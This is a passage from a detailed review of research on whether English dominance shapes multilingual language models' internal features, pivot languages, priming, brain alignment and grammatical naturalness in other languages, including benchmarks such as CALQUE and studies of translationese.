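A feature six times as common in English as in any other language still scores three-quarters of the maximum, so a fairly high score doesn't rule out a strong bias toward English.

Harrasse and colleagues averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that were active more often. In every 12-layer model, the average was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again toward the output. The model without English had the same curve, with its peak at layers 5 and 6. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B also showed the rise and fall, apart from a jump in the last layer that may come from how the team trained its transcoder. A second set of 4-layer models had about the same average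 in every layer. The team takes this as a sign that the pattern needs a certain depth, though these models were also trained on different text, a collection of simple stories.

A model doesn't need English, or any dominant language, to develop features that are active in all its languages. Harrasse and colleagues call this a property of the architecture, but add that English-dominant models may still align more closely with English than with other languages.

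### What the score leaves open

A score of 1 doesn't establish that a feature is neutral, because the score measures how often a feature is active in each language, not what activates it. For example, English is the only one of the five languages that treats one pair of trousers as plural; French *pantalon* and German *Hose* are singular. Suppose that each language has the same 1,000 sentences in translation, of which 190 mention several objects and 10 mention one pair of trousers. A feature that depends on the number of objects is active in 190 sentences of every language. A feature that also counts one pair of trousers as plural, as English does, is active in 200 sentences of every language, so both features score 1.

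A feature that followed each language's own grammar could even score as less multilingual than the English-shaped one. Chinese nouns rarely mark the plural, so a feature for plural marking might be active in 200 sentences of the other four languages and almost none in Chinese. Its score would be about $\ln 4/\ln 5 = 0.86$.

The matching curves are also weaker evidence than matching features would be, because two models could have identical curves made up of different features. The fourth working test of neutrality is whether the features themselves stay the same when the language mix changes. Harrasse and colleagues traced how features influence one another on prompts such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four" and found multilingual clusters in the middle layers under every mix. But they grouped features with similar descriptions into clusters by hand, so the "seasons" clusters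 in two models may not have the same boundaries.

They report that features specific to other languages overlap with English-specific features by 77% in the model trained on 20% English and by 84% in the model trained on 90%. These figures would directly measure the influence of English if they were sound, but they conflict with the team's own definition. A feature counts as specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. Those sequences can't be mostly French and also mostly English, so apart from exact ties the two sets should have no features in common. The percentages must measure something else, and they can't support a conclusion until the team explains them.

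A dominant language can leave a smaller one poorly connected to features that the model already has. When a model completes "The opposite of 'men' is", a cluster of features for men and women normally helps to produce the answer. When 90% of the training data was English, this cluster was missing in Arabic, and it appeared once the English share had fallen to 50%. Artificially adding it back made the model answer correctly in Arabic. Consistent with this, when the team continued training a model on Arabic, German or Chinese alone, the late layers, which turn shared features into words, changed most.

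Even in the balanced model, English activated the relevant clusters more strongly than the other languages did. Harrasse and colleagues attribute part of this to tokenisation. Although their tokeniser was trained on equal amounts of each language, it split Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average and English words into 1.53, and its splits matched morpheme boundaries much less often in Arabic. The first layers then have to piece Arabic words together before they can do anything else.

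### Models centred on Japanese or Chinese

The five-language experiment never made a language other than English dominant, so it can't show whether Japanese or Chinese would take over English's role. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this by applying the logit lens to three models, each with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. Llama 2 is English-centred. Swallow is Llama 2 with further training, mostly on Japanese. LLM-jp was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese from the start.

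The team extended the lens to words of several tokens. At a given layer, they took the probability of the first token, fed that token in, took the probability of the second, and multiplied the two. They used 166 words, choosing Chinese and Japanese pairs whose written forms differ, such as 原则 and 原則 ("principle"). This removes much of the uncertainty about shared characters that affects the Aya-23 results. The last three columns of the table show which language the team found with the lens in the middle layers.

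| Model | Training text | Writing Japanese | Writing Chinese | Writing French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2, then 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese | English and Japanese | Both, mostly English | Both, mostly English |
| LLM-jp | 50% English, 50% Japanese | Japanese | Mostly Japanese | Mostly English |

Swallow is the most surprising case. Japanese makes up less than 5% of all the tokens it saw across its two stages of training, but that was enough to bring Japanese into its middle layers. Recent training seems to count for more than its share of the total. In Swallow's translations between French and Chinese, Japanese was unexpectedly more probable when the model was writing French than when it was writing Chinese. Zhong and colleagues suspect that French–Chinese word pairs in the training text are the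 cause but can't check.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model pivots through whichever of its main languages is more closely related to the target. Of its two main languages, Japanese and English, LLM-jp uses Japanese as the pivot for Chinese. Chinese and Japanese share characters and many words, but their grammar is very different. Japanese puts the verb last and attaches endings to it, whereas Chinese usually has the same word order as English and almost no endings. If grammatical similarity determined the pivot, LLM-jp would be more likely to use English for Chinese. The choice appears to depend on shared vocabulary, which is also what the lens can detect.

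The pivot language, which the middle layers favour, may also affect the content of answers. Zhong and colleagues asked questions whose answers differ between cultures, such as which month the Japanese school year begins (April). In this small test, the middle layers favoured answers typical of the pivot language's culture, and later layers moved toward the answer that fitted the target language.

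Labelling a model "Chinese-trained" or "English-trained" can be misleading. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* selected Qwen 2.5 as its Chinese-trained model, but its method found English to be the latent language in 33 of 35 settings on the culture questions. For Gemma 3, its English-trained model, the method found Chinese to be the latent language in 11 of 35. Six of those 11 involved Japanese questions, and the classifier that assigned tokens to languages may have mistaken Japanese characters for Chinese ones. The best language for reasoning also varies between models. On maths problems in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026), a newer LLM-jp model averaged 49.2 when it reasoned in Japanese and 43.7 in English, while a newer Swallow model still did better in English.

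### Comparing models with listeners' brains

All the lens results depend on a model's own vocabulary. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, instead compared models with brain scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* for about 99 minutes in English, Mandarin or French. They gave each model the same text and fitted a regression that predicts activity at each point in the brain from the model's internal vectors. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity, divided by the highest correlation that the noise in the scans allows.

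| Model | Main training language | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | English (about 90%) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | Chinese (about 55%) | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| BLOOM-7B | Many | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| XLM-R | Many | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B have the same architecture and size but nearly opposite results. LLaMA-2 scores high on English and low on Chinese, and Baichuan2 does the reverse. Baichuan2's lowest score is on French, slightly below English, although the abstract describes English as its worst language. The models' training text and tokenisers both differ. LLaMA-2's tokeniser splits a Chinese word into 3.8 tokens on average and Baichuan2's into 1.6, which could explain part of LLaMA-2's low Chinese score. Tokenisation can't explain Baichuan2's low English score, because the two tokenisers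 split English words about equally. English therefore seems to have no special fit with the brain, and a model fits listeners of its main training language best.

Despite the title, typology plays some part. Guo and colleagues measured grammatical distance as the share of features on which two languages differ in Grambank, a database of grammar. For English-dominant models, the scores fell with distance from English even after adjustment for training share. The fall was 2.3 times as steep in a frontal region associated with syntax as in a temporal region associated with word meaning. Each slope rests on only three languages, so the exact ratio means little. A difference in brain signal between the regions could also make the slopes differ.

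The pattern is more believable because it appears in the single-region scores of models with different main languages. In Baichuan2, the score for the syntax region drops from 0.79 for Chinese to 0.41 for English, while the score for the word-meaning region drops only from 0.90 to 0.68. XLM-R does equally well on all three languages overall, but its syntax score is 0.78 for English and 0.64 for Chinese, while its word-meaning scores are almost identical (0.89 and 0.88). Each language group was scanned at a different institution, which could distort any single comparison, but this would not easily make Chinese the weaker language in LLaMA-2 and English the weaker one in Baichuan2.

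A model's vectors for different languages thus seem to diverge more in grammar than in word meaning, whichever language dominates. *Investigating the Structural Properties of Linguistic Biases in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) fits with this, reporting that across four models and 13 languages, internal vectors are more alike for languages with more similar syntax. That is a correlation. Neither study can show whether the grammar that languages share has English boundaries, because both measure only how close the vectors are.

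### Is priming equally strong in both directions?

The first working test of neutrality, equal transfer in both directions, needs a different experiment, structural priming, which comes from psychology. People who have just heard "The cowboy shows the pirate an apple" become more likely to say "The chef gives the swimmer a hat" rather than "The chef gives a hat to the swimmer", even though the sentences have almost no words in common. In bilingual people, this also works across languages. If a Dutch sentence raises the probability of an English sentence with the same structure, the two languages probably share a representation of that structure.

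Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, illustrate the measurement with invented numbers. Suppose that, after a sentence of the "to the pirate" type, a model gives a new sentence of that type a probability of 0.04 and its alternative 0.01. The first type's share of the total is $0.04/(0.04+0.01) = 0.80$. After a sentence of the other type, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.02, so the share is 0.60. The priming effect is the difference, 0.20.

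The tests covered five sizes of XGLM and two of PolyLM, both multilingual model families. The table shows how many models had a statistically significant effect in each direction. Its counts for Greek leave out the PolyLM models, which were not trained on Greek.

| Language paired with English | Structure | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | Possessives | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
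| Spanish | Passives | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Polish | Passives | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Greek | Passives | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Polish and Greek prime English much more reliably than English primes them, but Spanish shows the opposite tendency, so the asymmetry isn't general. Michaelov and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have had too little Polish and Greek text, or English may be easier to prime because its word order is fixed, so a model has to represent word order explicitly to write it well. A fair comparison would divide each effect by within-language priming. But all the models showed Greek-to-Greek priming, even the PolyLM models with no Greek in their intended training data. Those models probably showed it because the prime and target repeated words such as *apó* ("by"), so within-language priming overstates how much priming to expect between languages.

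Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, ruled out the first explanation by training their own models. They paired English with Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek and varied which language came first. Each model trained on only its first language for the first half of training, then on either an equal mix of both languages or only the second. Two orders and two schedules for each of the four pairs gave 16 models of 124 million parameters each.

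In the models with a mixed second half, the second language made up 25% of all the training text. When English was the second language, priming into English was significant for every set of test sentences. When English came first, priming into the second language was significant for only two of the five sets. English kept its advantage as a target whether the model learned it first or second. This advantage can't come from having the most text, because the comparison gives each target language the same 25% share.

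In the English–Dutch model, priming was absent before training included Dutch but stable after only about 600 training steps, or 4.9 million Dutch tokens. This suggests that the model attached Dutch to structures it had already learned from English. Priming also lasted better when the other language was more similar to English. When the second half of training contained only the second language, the models largely forgot the first, but priming survived in all the Dutch and Spanish models and mostly disappeared in the Polish and Greek ones.

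Arnett and colleagues favour word order as the explanation, but they note that some of the text they treated as Dutch was probably English. In the models that began with Dutch, the loss on English fell quickly before the models were supposed to have seen any. Such leakage would give the models extra English and strengthen priming into it. Every language pair in both studies also includes English. Testing priming between Spanish and Polish in both directions would show whether the asymmetry is specific to English or occurs with any language that has fixed word order.

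Even taken at face value, the models' failure of the symmetry test fits better with English sentences being easy to influence than with the models imposing English grammar on other languages. A model that imposed English grammar would use English's directions everywhere, so effects should carry over better from English than into it. Priming into Polish and Greek shows the opposite.

### Whose category of subject?

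An older study came closer to testing category boundaries. In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Chi and colleagues (2021) used Multilingual BERT, an early multilingual model from Google, to train classifiers that tell subjects from objects in sentences like "the boy hits the girl". They then applied the classifiers to sentences with only one participant, like "the girl sleeps". English groups the sleeper with the hitter, while case marking in Hunzib groups her with the person hit.

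Each classifier's decisions reflected the grouping in the language it was trained on. The model's vectors therefore carried each language's own alignment, although no single input sentence shows it. The decisions also depended on case, on whether the sentence was passive, and on whether the noun was animate, so "subject" in this model was a matter of degree rather than a sharp syntactic category. These classifiers have the usual limits of probes, and Multilingual BERT fills in missing words instead of writing text. But the classifiers should not have differed in this way if the model had applied a single English category of subject to every language.

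### Which effects follow the dominant language

The pivot language seen through the lens and the fit with listeners' brains both depend on the training mix. These measures reflect how close the shared space is to a particular language. When Japanese or Chinese has enough weight in training, it takes over at least part of the position that English has in Llama 2. The mix also affects how well a minority language connects to shared features, as the Arabic antonyms show. The shared middle exists whatever the mix, and so do the greater divergence in grammar, the strong priming into English and the advantage that English keeps with equal data. Word order, tokenisation and stray English text can account for much of the last two.

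None of the experiments that varied the language mix checked category boundaries, but Harrasse and colleagues have released models and transcoders that make this possible. In the model trained without English, a plural feature should be inactive on phrases for a single pair of trousers in French, German and Arabic, since none of its training languages treats the noun as plural. If the corresponding feature is active on those phrases in the model trained on 90% English, English has shaped the category itself and not only the words nearest to it.

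## Does English grammar show up in what models accept and write in other languages?

If English has shaped a model's grammatical categories, its influence should also appear in the sentences to which the model assigns high probability and in the text it writes. This evidence is indirect, because a model with neutral shared features could still produce English-like wording at the last step, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku writes English words by default. But researchers can collect it from any model without examining its internals, and they have found English-like patterns in Spanish, Greek, French, Chinese, Japanese and other languages. The cause is harder to establish, because a model could learn the same patterns from text translated from English by people or machines.

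### Optional pronouns and free word order

Some languages have two correct ways to build a sentence, only one of which resembles English. Spanish speakers usually leave out a subject pronoun but can include it, as in *Yo volveré*, "I will return". Greek allows the subject before or after the verb, so a sentence in a sports report can read, word for word, "The score of the game opened Wayne Rooney", meaning that Rooney opened the scoring. Papadimitriou, Lopez and Jurafsky (2022), in *Multilingual BERT has an accent*, tested whether Multilingual BERT leans toward the English-like option.

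They took natural sentences from the Universal Dependencies collection. The Spanish set had 283 sentences with a pronoun and 2,656 without one. The Greek set had 1,446 with the subject first and 425 with the verb first. In each sentence $x$ they picked one word $w(x)$ to stand for the construction: the main verb in Spanish, and whichever of subject and verb came first in Greek. They then divided the model's average score for that word in the English-like sentences, $C_p$, by its average in the others, $C_d$:

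$$r_{\text{model}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|C_p|}\sum_{x\in C_p} P_{\text{model}}(w(x)\mid x)}{\frac{1}{|C_d|}\sum_{x\in C_d} P_{\text{model}}(w(x)\mid x)}$$

One model's ratio is hard to interpret, because the two groups of sentences may differ in length or topic. To control for such differences, the team computed the ratio on the same sentences for monolingual models of Spanish (BETO) and Greek (GreekBERT). Multilingual BERT's ratio was significantly higher than the monolingual model's in both languages.

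The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of English. English was the largest language in Multilingual BERT's training data, but French and German also require subject pronouns, and their influence would look the same. The monolingual models also learned from different text. Papadimitriou and colleagues leave two explanations open. A dominant language may distort the shared space, or the non-English training data may contain a lot of translated text, as Wikipedia often does.

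### Text that models write in French and Chinese

Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, studied the text models write instead of how they score sentences. They asked six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to describe 3,722 Wikipedia topics in English, French and Chinese, then compared the descriptions with the Wikipedia articles in each language. They compared whole collections of text because a passive sentence in Chinese looks normal on its own, but hundreds of them don't. Their annotators found it hard to judge naturalness from single texts.

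Their lexical measure compares how often each word occurs in human text ($P$) and in the model's text ($Q$):

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\|Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, so identical word frequencies give 0. For the syntactic measure, a parser turns each sentence into a tree that links every word to the word it depends on. Each word starts with its part of speech as a label. Two rounds of relabelling add information about neighbouring words, and the similarity $K$ of two trees is the number of matching labels. The divergence then compares average similarities among human sentences ($hh$), among model sentences ($mm$) and between the two groups ($hm$):

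$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \bar K_{hh} + \bar K_{mm} - 2\bar K_{hm}$$

The table gives both measures as percentages, where lower means more natural. The human column compares one set of human texts with another.

| Measure | Language | Human | Closest model | Farthest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | English | 23.1 | 23.3 | 30.4 |
| Lexical | French | 24.3 | 28.7 | 38.4 |
| Lexical | Chinese | 25.9 | 33.3 | 41.0 |
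| Syntactic | English | 3.5 | 13.6 | 22.2 |
| Syntactic | French | 3.2 | 11.3 | 24.2 |
| Syntactic | Chinese | 2.9 | 10.3 | 23.3 |

In vocabulary, the best model nearly matches people in English and falls further behind in French and Chinese. The syntactic scores can't be compared across languages because the parser analyses the three in different detail. They do show a large gap between models and people in English, so a model's syntax can be unnatural for reasons unrelated to English influence. The oldest Qwen model was the least natural on every measure, even in Chinese, its developer's language. Guo and colleagues suspect the reason is Alibaba's use of machine-generated training text.

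Particular patterns in the Chinese that Llama-3.1-8B wrote are better evidence of an English accent. The team counted how often certain sequences of parts of speech appeared among 40,000 sequences of the same length.

| Pattern | English example | Human English | Human Chinese | Llama's Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective, conjunction, adjective | "blue and white" | 37 | 4 | 22 |
| Pronoun, auxiliary, verb | "he was named" | 175 | 10 | 56 |
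| Preposition, determiner, noun, preposition | "at the end of" | 300 | 3 | 22 |

Chinese writers often leave out "and" between adjectives, and they use fewer passives than English writers. When Llama wrote in Chinese, it used "and" between adjectives and passives five to seven times as often as Chinese writers, though much less often than English writers. The team chose these patterns because they were common in English and in Llama's Chinese but rare in native Chinese, so the counts illustrate Llama's English accent but don't measure its overall strength. Llama-3.1 was still the closest of the six models to native Chinese syntax.

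They also reduced the problem with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferred answers were Chinese texts written by people, and the rejected ones were mostly the same texts after a language model had translated them into English and back. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on essays and on question answering, using rejected answers from either model. The trained models did better than the original versions in 15 of 16 comparisons. The biggest gain was in Llama's syntactic divergence on questions, which fell from 12.2 to 9.4. On essays, it fell at best from 12.6 to 11.8. Scores on a Chinese knowledge test rose slightly.

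In one essay, the original Llama ended a table-tennis contest with the passive "the winner was announced", which is grammatical but rare in Chinese. The retrained version wrote that the fastest player won. The team didn't try French, for which they found no instruction data by native writers. Their success shows that Chinese that has passed through English shares faults with model-written Chinese, but both kinds of training history could produce those faults.

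### The CALQUE benchmark

Counting patterns in free text can't show whether a model knows the native way to express a particular meaning. To test that, Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *I play of the cello*, built a benchmark called CALQUE (a calque is an over-literal translation). It is based on strategies, the grammatical patterns that a language conventionally uses for a given meaning. For example, to say that someone plays the cello, English makes the cello a direct object, while French puts *de* before it. Each contrast like this gives four sentences.

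| | French strategy | English strategy |
|---|---|---|
| In French | *Je joue du violoncelle* (native) | *Je joue le violoncelle* (transferred) |
| In English | "I play of the cello" (transferred) | "I play the cello" (native) |

The benchmark has 669 meanings in three groups: things that happen to body parts, everyday activities such as playing chess or washing dishes, and sensory experience. In German, for example, the water "feels itself cold", and in Swedish someone "bedded the bed". The languages are English, German, Swedish, French, Portuguese, Chinese and Japanese. Native speakers compared the two versions in each language, and the team kept only pairs in which the speakers strongly or weakly preferred the native one. That left 5,583 pairs: 1,660 in English, 2,671 in the other six languages and 1,252 in a separate Japanese control.

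To see which sentence a model favours, the team used a score called SLOR:

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(S) = \frac{\log p(S) - \log p_{\text{uni}}(S)}{|S|}, \qquad \Delta = \mathrm{SLOR}(S_{\text{native}}) - \mathrm{SLOR}(S_{\text{trans}})$$

Here $p(S)$ is the probability the model gives the sentence and $|S|$ is its number of tokens. The unigram probability $p_{\text{uni}}(S)$ depends only on how common the tokens are. Subtracting its log keeps a sentence from scoring lower just because it contains rare words. Suppose a native sentence has 10 tokens, a log probability of −40 and a unigram log probability of −90. It scores $(-40+90)/10 = 5.0$. If the transferred version has 12 tokens and the corresponding log probabilities are −44 and −110, it scores $(-44+110)/12 = 5.5$. The difference $\Delta$ is −0.5, so the model favours the English pattern and fails the pair.

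In this example the native sentence has the higher total log probability, −40 against −44, but subtracting the unigram term gives the transferred one the higher score, 66 against 50. Dividing by length narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it. This scoring can favour a longer sentence if its extra words are much easier to predict in context than their general frequency suggests. In the Japanese pair for "I scratched my back", the native sentence has no pronouns and the transferred one has both "I" and "my". All 28 models the study classes as English-centred scored the longer sentence higher. The team found a similar pattern with a plain average of log probabilities, but that measure can also favour longer sentences.

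They tested 39 models, counting 28 as English-centred and 11 as more focused on other languages. The English-centred group includes Aya and EuroLLM, whose developers emphasised other languages, so the label doesn't always mean "trained mostly on English". The table shows how often three models failed and the share of pairs in which the native speaker had a strong preference. Chinese Llama 2 and Swallow use the same 13-billion-parameter base model, but Chinese Llama 2's developers added Chinese training text, while Swallow's added mostly Japanese text.

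| Language of the pairs | Strong preferences | Gemma 4 31B | Swallow | Chinese Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 5.1% | 6.2% | 4.4% |
| French | 75% | 18.7% | 28.9% | 24.3% |
| Chinese | 54% | 36.5% | 54.4% | 41.2% |
| German | 57% | 37.8% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Swedish | 60% | 43.0% | 50.7% | 54.1% |
| Japanese | 56% | 45.9% | 37.8% | 63.6% |
| Portuguese | 58% | 57.4% | 72.6% | 70.0% |

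A model choosing at random would fail to pick the native sentence about half the time. In Portuguese, all three models fail more often than that, so they systematically favour the English pattern. Every model here does best by far in English, including those with extra Japanese or Chinese training data.

The benchmark widens the gap between English and the other languages because a larger share of its English pairs have one strongly preferred version. "I play of the cello" is plainly wrong, while German *Ich habe meine Zähne geputzt* ("I have brushed my teeth") is only less usual than the version without "my". French has the second-largest share of strong preferences and the second-lowest failure rates. Nakai and colleagues therefore use only pairs with a strong preference in their main comparison, and English-centred models still separate the two versions better in English.

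The other feature is that the team selected difficult contrasts. They searched writing by English-speaking learners of the other six languages, along with native speakers' corrections, and began with the kinds of mistake that Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, often scored above the correction. They set aside patterns on which the model always favoured the correction. They did not run an equivalent search for foreign patterns that models accept in English. The failure rates would therefore be lower for ordinary French or Japanese, and some of the English advantage comes from the selection.

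The comparison between Swallow and Chinese Llama 2 is stronger evidence because both models were tested on the same pairs. Swallow's failure rate was 26 points lower than Chinese Llama 2's on the Japanese pairs and 13 points higher on the Chinese pairs. Further training on a language teaches a model some of that language's native strategies. Across the 11 models focused on other languages, native strategies had a clearer lead in the focus language than in other non-English languages. The benefit isn't uniform, though. Lucie, a French-focused model, failed on 28.3% of the French pairs, more than Gemma 4.

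### English patterns against five other languages in Japanese

The Japanese control tests whether models have particular trouble rejecting English patterns or struggle to reject any foreign pattern in a language they know less well. It compares the same native Japanese sentence with alternatives, also written in Japanese, that follow either the English strategy or the German, Swedish, French, Portuguese or Chinese one. The comparison uses only meanings for which native judgement strongly favoured the Japanese strategy over both alternatives. Models generally had more trouble rejecting the English-derived sentence ($p \approx 8 \times 10^{-9}$).

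This is the study's best evidence that the influence comes from English in particular, but it has weaknesses. The team wrote the control sentences by hand, whereas GPT-5.1 drafted most of the main dataset before people corrected it, so models may assign higher probability to the English-derived sentences because of how they were written. The search for contrasts also favoured English patterns that a model had trouble rejecting in Japanese, with no such filter for German or Portuguese patterns. Japanese is also the only language with a control.

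### Size, agreement between models, and annotators

Larger models were hardly better at this. From the smallest Gemma 4 base model to the largest, the failure rate fell from 63.2% to 57.4% in Portuguese, stayed at about 46% in Japanese, and rose from 31.1% to 36.5% in Chinese. In the team's regressions on four model families, the strength of the human preference predicted $\Delta$ in all four (standardised coefficients of 0.12 to 0.31), while model size had little association with $\Delta$. Larger models do perform better on other tests of multilingual grammar, such as those for subject–verb agreement.

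Instruction tuning also had little effect in the regressions, but some models changed a lot. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 failed on 6.2% of English pairs before tuning and 52.8% after. A model tuned for conversation probably gives unreliable probabilities to bare sentences, so base models are better evidence here.

English-centred models also tended to do well or badly on the same pairs. The rank correlations between their $\Delta$ values were about 0.76 to 0.84, even for models from different developers, compared with 0.36 to 0.64 between these models and the ones focused on other languages. That suggests a common cause in training rather than something specific to one architecture. The cause could be the dominance of English, but models trained on the same web crawl would also share its translated pages, and the scoring method would favour the same long sentences in all of them.

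For most languages, one native speaker, usually an author, made the primary judgements, and a second person judged a sample of 50 pairs. The two agreed on whether the preference was strong in 74% to 86% of cases. In the Japanese control sample, the first annotator had preferred the native sentence every time, but the second did so in only 35 of 50 pairs. A model that fails on a fifth of the German pairs may therefore differ from the first annotator's judgements no more often than another German speaker would, although the failure rates of 40% or more are too high to explain this way.

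In some pairs, the two sentences differ in more than their strategy. In the Japanese pair for "played chess", which all 28 English-centred models failed, the native sentence uses the plain verb form and the transferred one uses the polite form. A Swedish pair has "the food" in one sentence and "the meal" in the other.

### Did the models learn the accent from translations?

Translated text carries traces of its source language, which researchers call translationese. Models train on a lot of it. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) examines 6.38 billion web sentences with translations elsewhere on the web. About 57% belong to sets of translations in three or more languages, and sentences in languages with less text tend to belong to larger sets, which points to machine translation. The 57% excludes web pages with no matching translation, so it isn't the translated share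 of the web. Nakai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of translated text from that of English dominance.

A model can pick up traces of a foreign language's grammar from translations alone. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) trained small models only on English text that Google's Gemma 3 had translated from 24 other languages. She tested them on BLiMP, a set of English minimal pairs (two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one of them wrong). With a gigabyte of text, a model trained on native English chose the correct sentence in 75.4% of pairs. For the source languages with enough text, the models trained on translations scored between 69.0% (from Javanese) and 74.4% (from Swedish). Models tended to do better when the source language's syntax was closer to that of English (correlation 0.61). Because the models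 saw only English, the source languages could have affected them only through the translations. Kunz notes that the effect may be stronger for translations into languages that machines translate less well.

A model's dominant language can also give it an accent in another language without translation. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small bilingual models on English and one of 15 first languages, introducing English at the start or after a quarter, half or three-quarters of training. They filtered out sentences that mixed languages. For each model, they counted the BLiMP pairs that it got wrong and an English-only model got right. When English was present from the start, these errors were only weakly related to how far the first language's syntax was from English (an absolute rank correlation of 0.37, not significant).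 When English was introduced after three-quarters of training, the absolute correlation was 0.74.

All the models got their English text from the same collection, so translated pages in it can't explain why the errors depended on the first language. Starting English late also meant less training on it, which would hurt every model but doesn't obviously explain why errors followed grammatical distance so closely. The experiment therefore shows a dominant language interfering with a weaker one, but English was the weaker language, and the models were far smaller than those in CALQUE.

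Studies of finished models can't show as clearly how much each of the two causes contributes. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell human translations from native text, then ran them on text generated by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3. The German classifier marked 60.2% of Gemini's texts and 37.6% of Llama's as translated, and the Spanish one marked 56.6% and 34.7%. The rates were lower in Greek and Pashto, although models are trained on less text in those languages and might be expected to rely on English more.

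Valentini and colleagues suggest that models are trained on more translated German and Spanish than translated Greek or Pashto. This is hard to reconcile with the web study, which found that languages with less text share more translations with other languages. The Pashto classifier was also less accurate (87.5%, against over 99% for the rest), and some of its "native" Wikipedia text may be translated. Their native German annotator, who saw only single sentences, judged none of Gemini's to be translations. The classifier relies largely on frequencies, such as how often German writers use *auch* ("also"), which a reader can't judge from one sentence.

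More native text seems to weaken the English accent, whatever its cause. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) pairs flawed machine translations of 600 film and television subtitles with idiomatic versions, such as the literal *Låt oss gå* ("Let us go") with *Nu går vi* ("Now we go"). Models assigned the idiomatic version a higher probability in 46% to 58% of pairs, but in only 32% to 49% when the prompt asked for a translation and included the English sentence. Including the English source made the problem worse, but the models had little preference for idiomatic Swedish even without it.

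Meta's Llama 3 8B chose the idiomatic version in 47.8% of pairs, and a version that AI Sweden had trained further on Scandinavian text did so in 56.7%. On an older set of Swedish pairs, limited to sentences of equal length with a clear human preference, the same training raised the rate from 56.7% to 81.3%. This comparison avoids CALQUE's length problem. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) similarly reports that further training on native text raised the syntax scores of models first trained on machine-translated text, by about 2 to 7 points in Indonesian and 7 to 11 in Tamil. The models may have unlearned some of the translationese, though extra training of any kind might also have helped. Neither result separates the influence of English text from that of translations from English, because adding native text reduces the share of both in the training data.

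The five-language models that Harrasse and colleagues trained could be used to tell the causes apart, since one of them had no English and CALQUE covers French, German and Chinese. If that model favoured *Je joue le violoncelle* as often as the model trained on 90% English did, English dominance couldn't be responsible, and translated French in the training text would be the more likely source. If the preference grew with the English share while the kind of French text stayed the same, dominance would be the better explanation. Both models are very small, so researchers would first have to check that they know the French pattern well enough for a failure to be informative.

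## Do models keep distinctions of meaning that English does not make?

Brinkmann and colleagues suspect that shared concepts lean toward English in meaning as well as in grammar. When a model carries over an English sentence pattern, as in the French *Je joue le violoncelle*, it phrases the right meaning in the wrong way. It could also get the meaning wrong by treating two things as one because English has a single word or verb form for both.

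Such a mistake can have causes other than English. A model that has read very little Lingala will make errors in Lingala whatever language dominated its training. To attribute errors to English, researchers have to show that the errors follow English patterns in particular, and few studies so far include a control that can show this.

### Word senses that only English has

French *cravate* means a necktie, while English "tie" can also mean a cord or a knot. When researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B for the meanings of *cravate*, it listed "cord" among them and wrote a sentence about trees tied up with neckties. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag, 2026) calls this spilling and presents a test for it.

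They picked the 100 English words with the most meanings in WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, and had GPT-4o translate each one into Russian, French, Chinese, Japanese, Italian, German, Portuguese, Spanish and Hindi. They then asked 16 models, in the language of each translation, for exactly five distinct meanings of the translated word, with three example sentences per meaning. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared every meaning with a dictionary of that language. The spilling rate is the percentage of meanings Gemini rejected. The table shows five of the 16 models, including those with the highest and lowest average rates.

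| Model | Average of nine languages | Spanish | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41 | 46.9 | 41.3 | 34.1 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 24 | 35.6 | 25.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21 | 32.8 | 16.6 | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28 | 36.8 | 42.8 | 20.0 |
| Apertus-70B | 20 | 34.4 | 13.2 | 14.8 |

At both sizes, the Llama model showed more spillover than the models it was compared with. This is consistent with English-heavy training being the cause, but the models also differ in their developers and training recipes.

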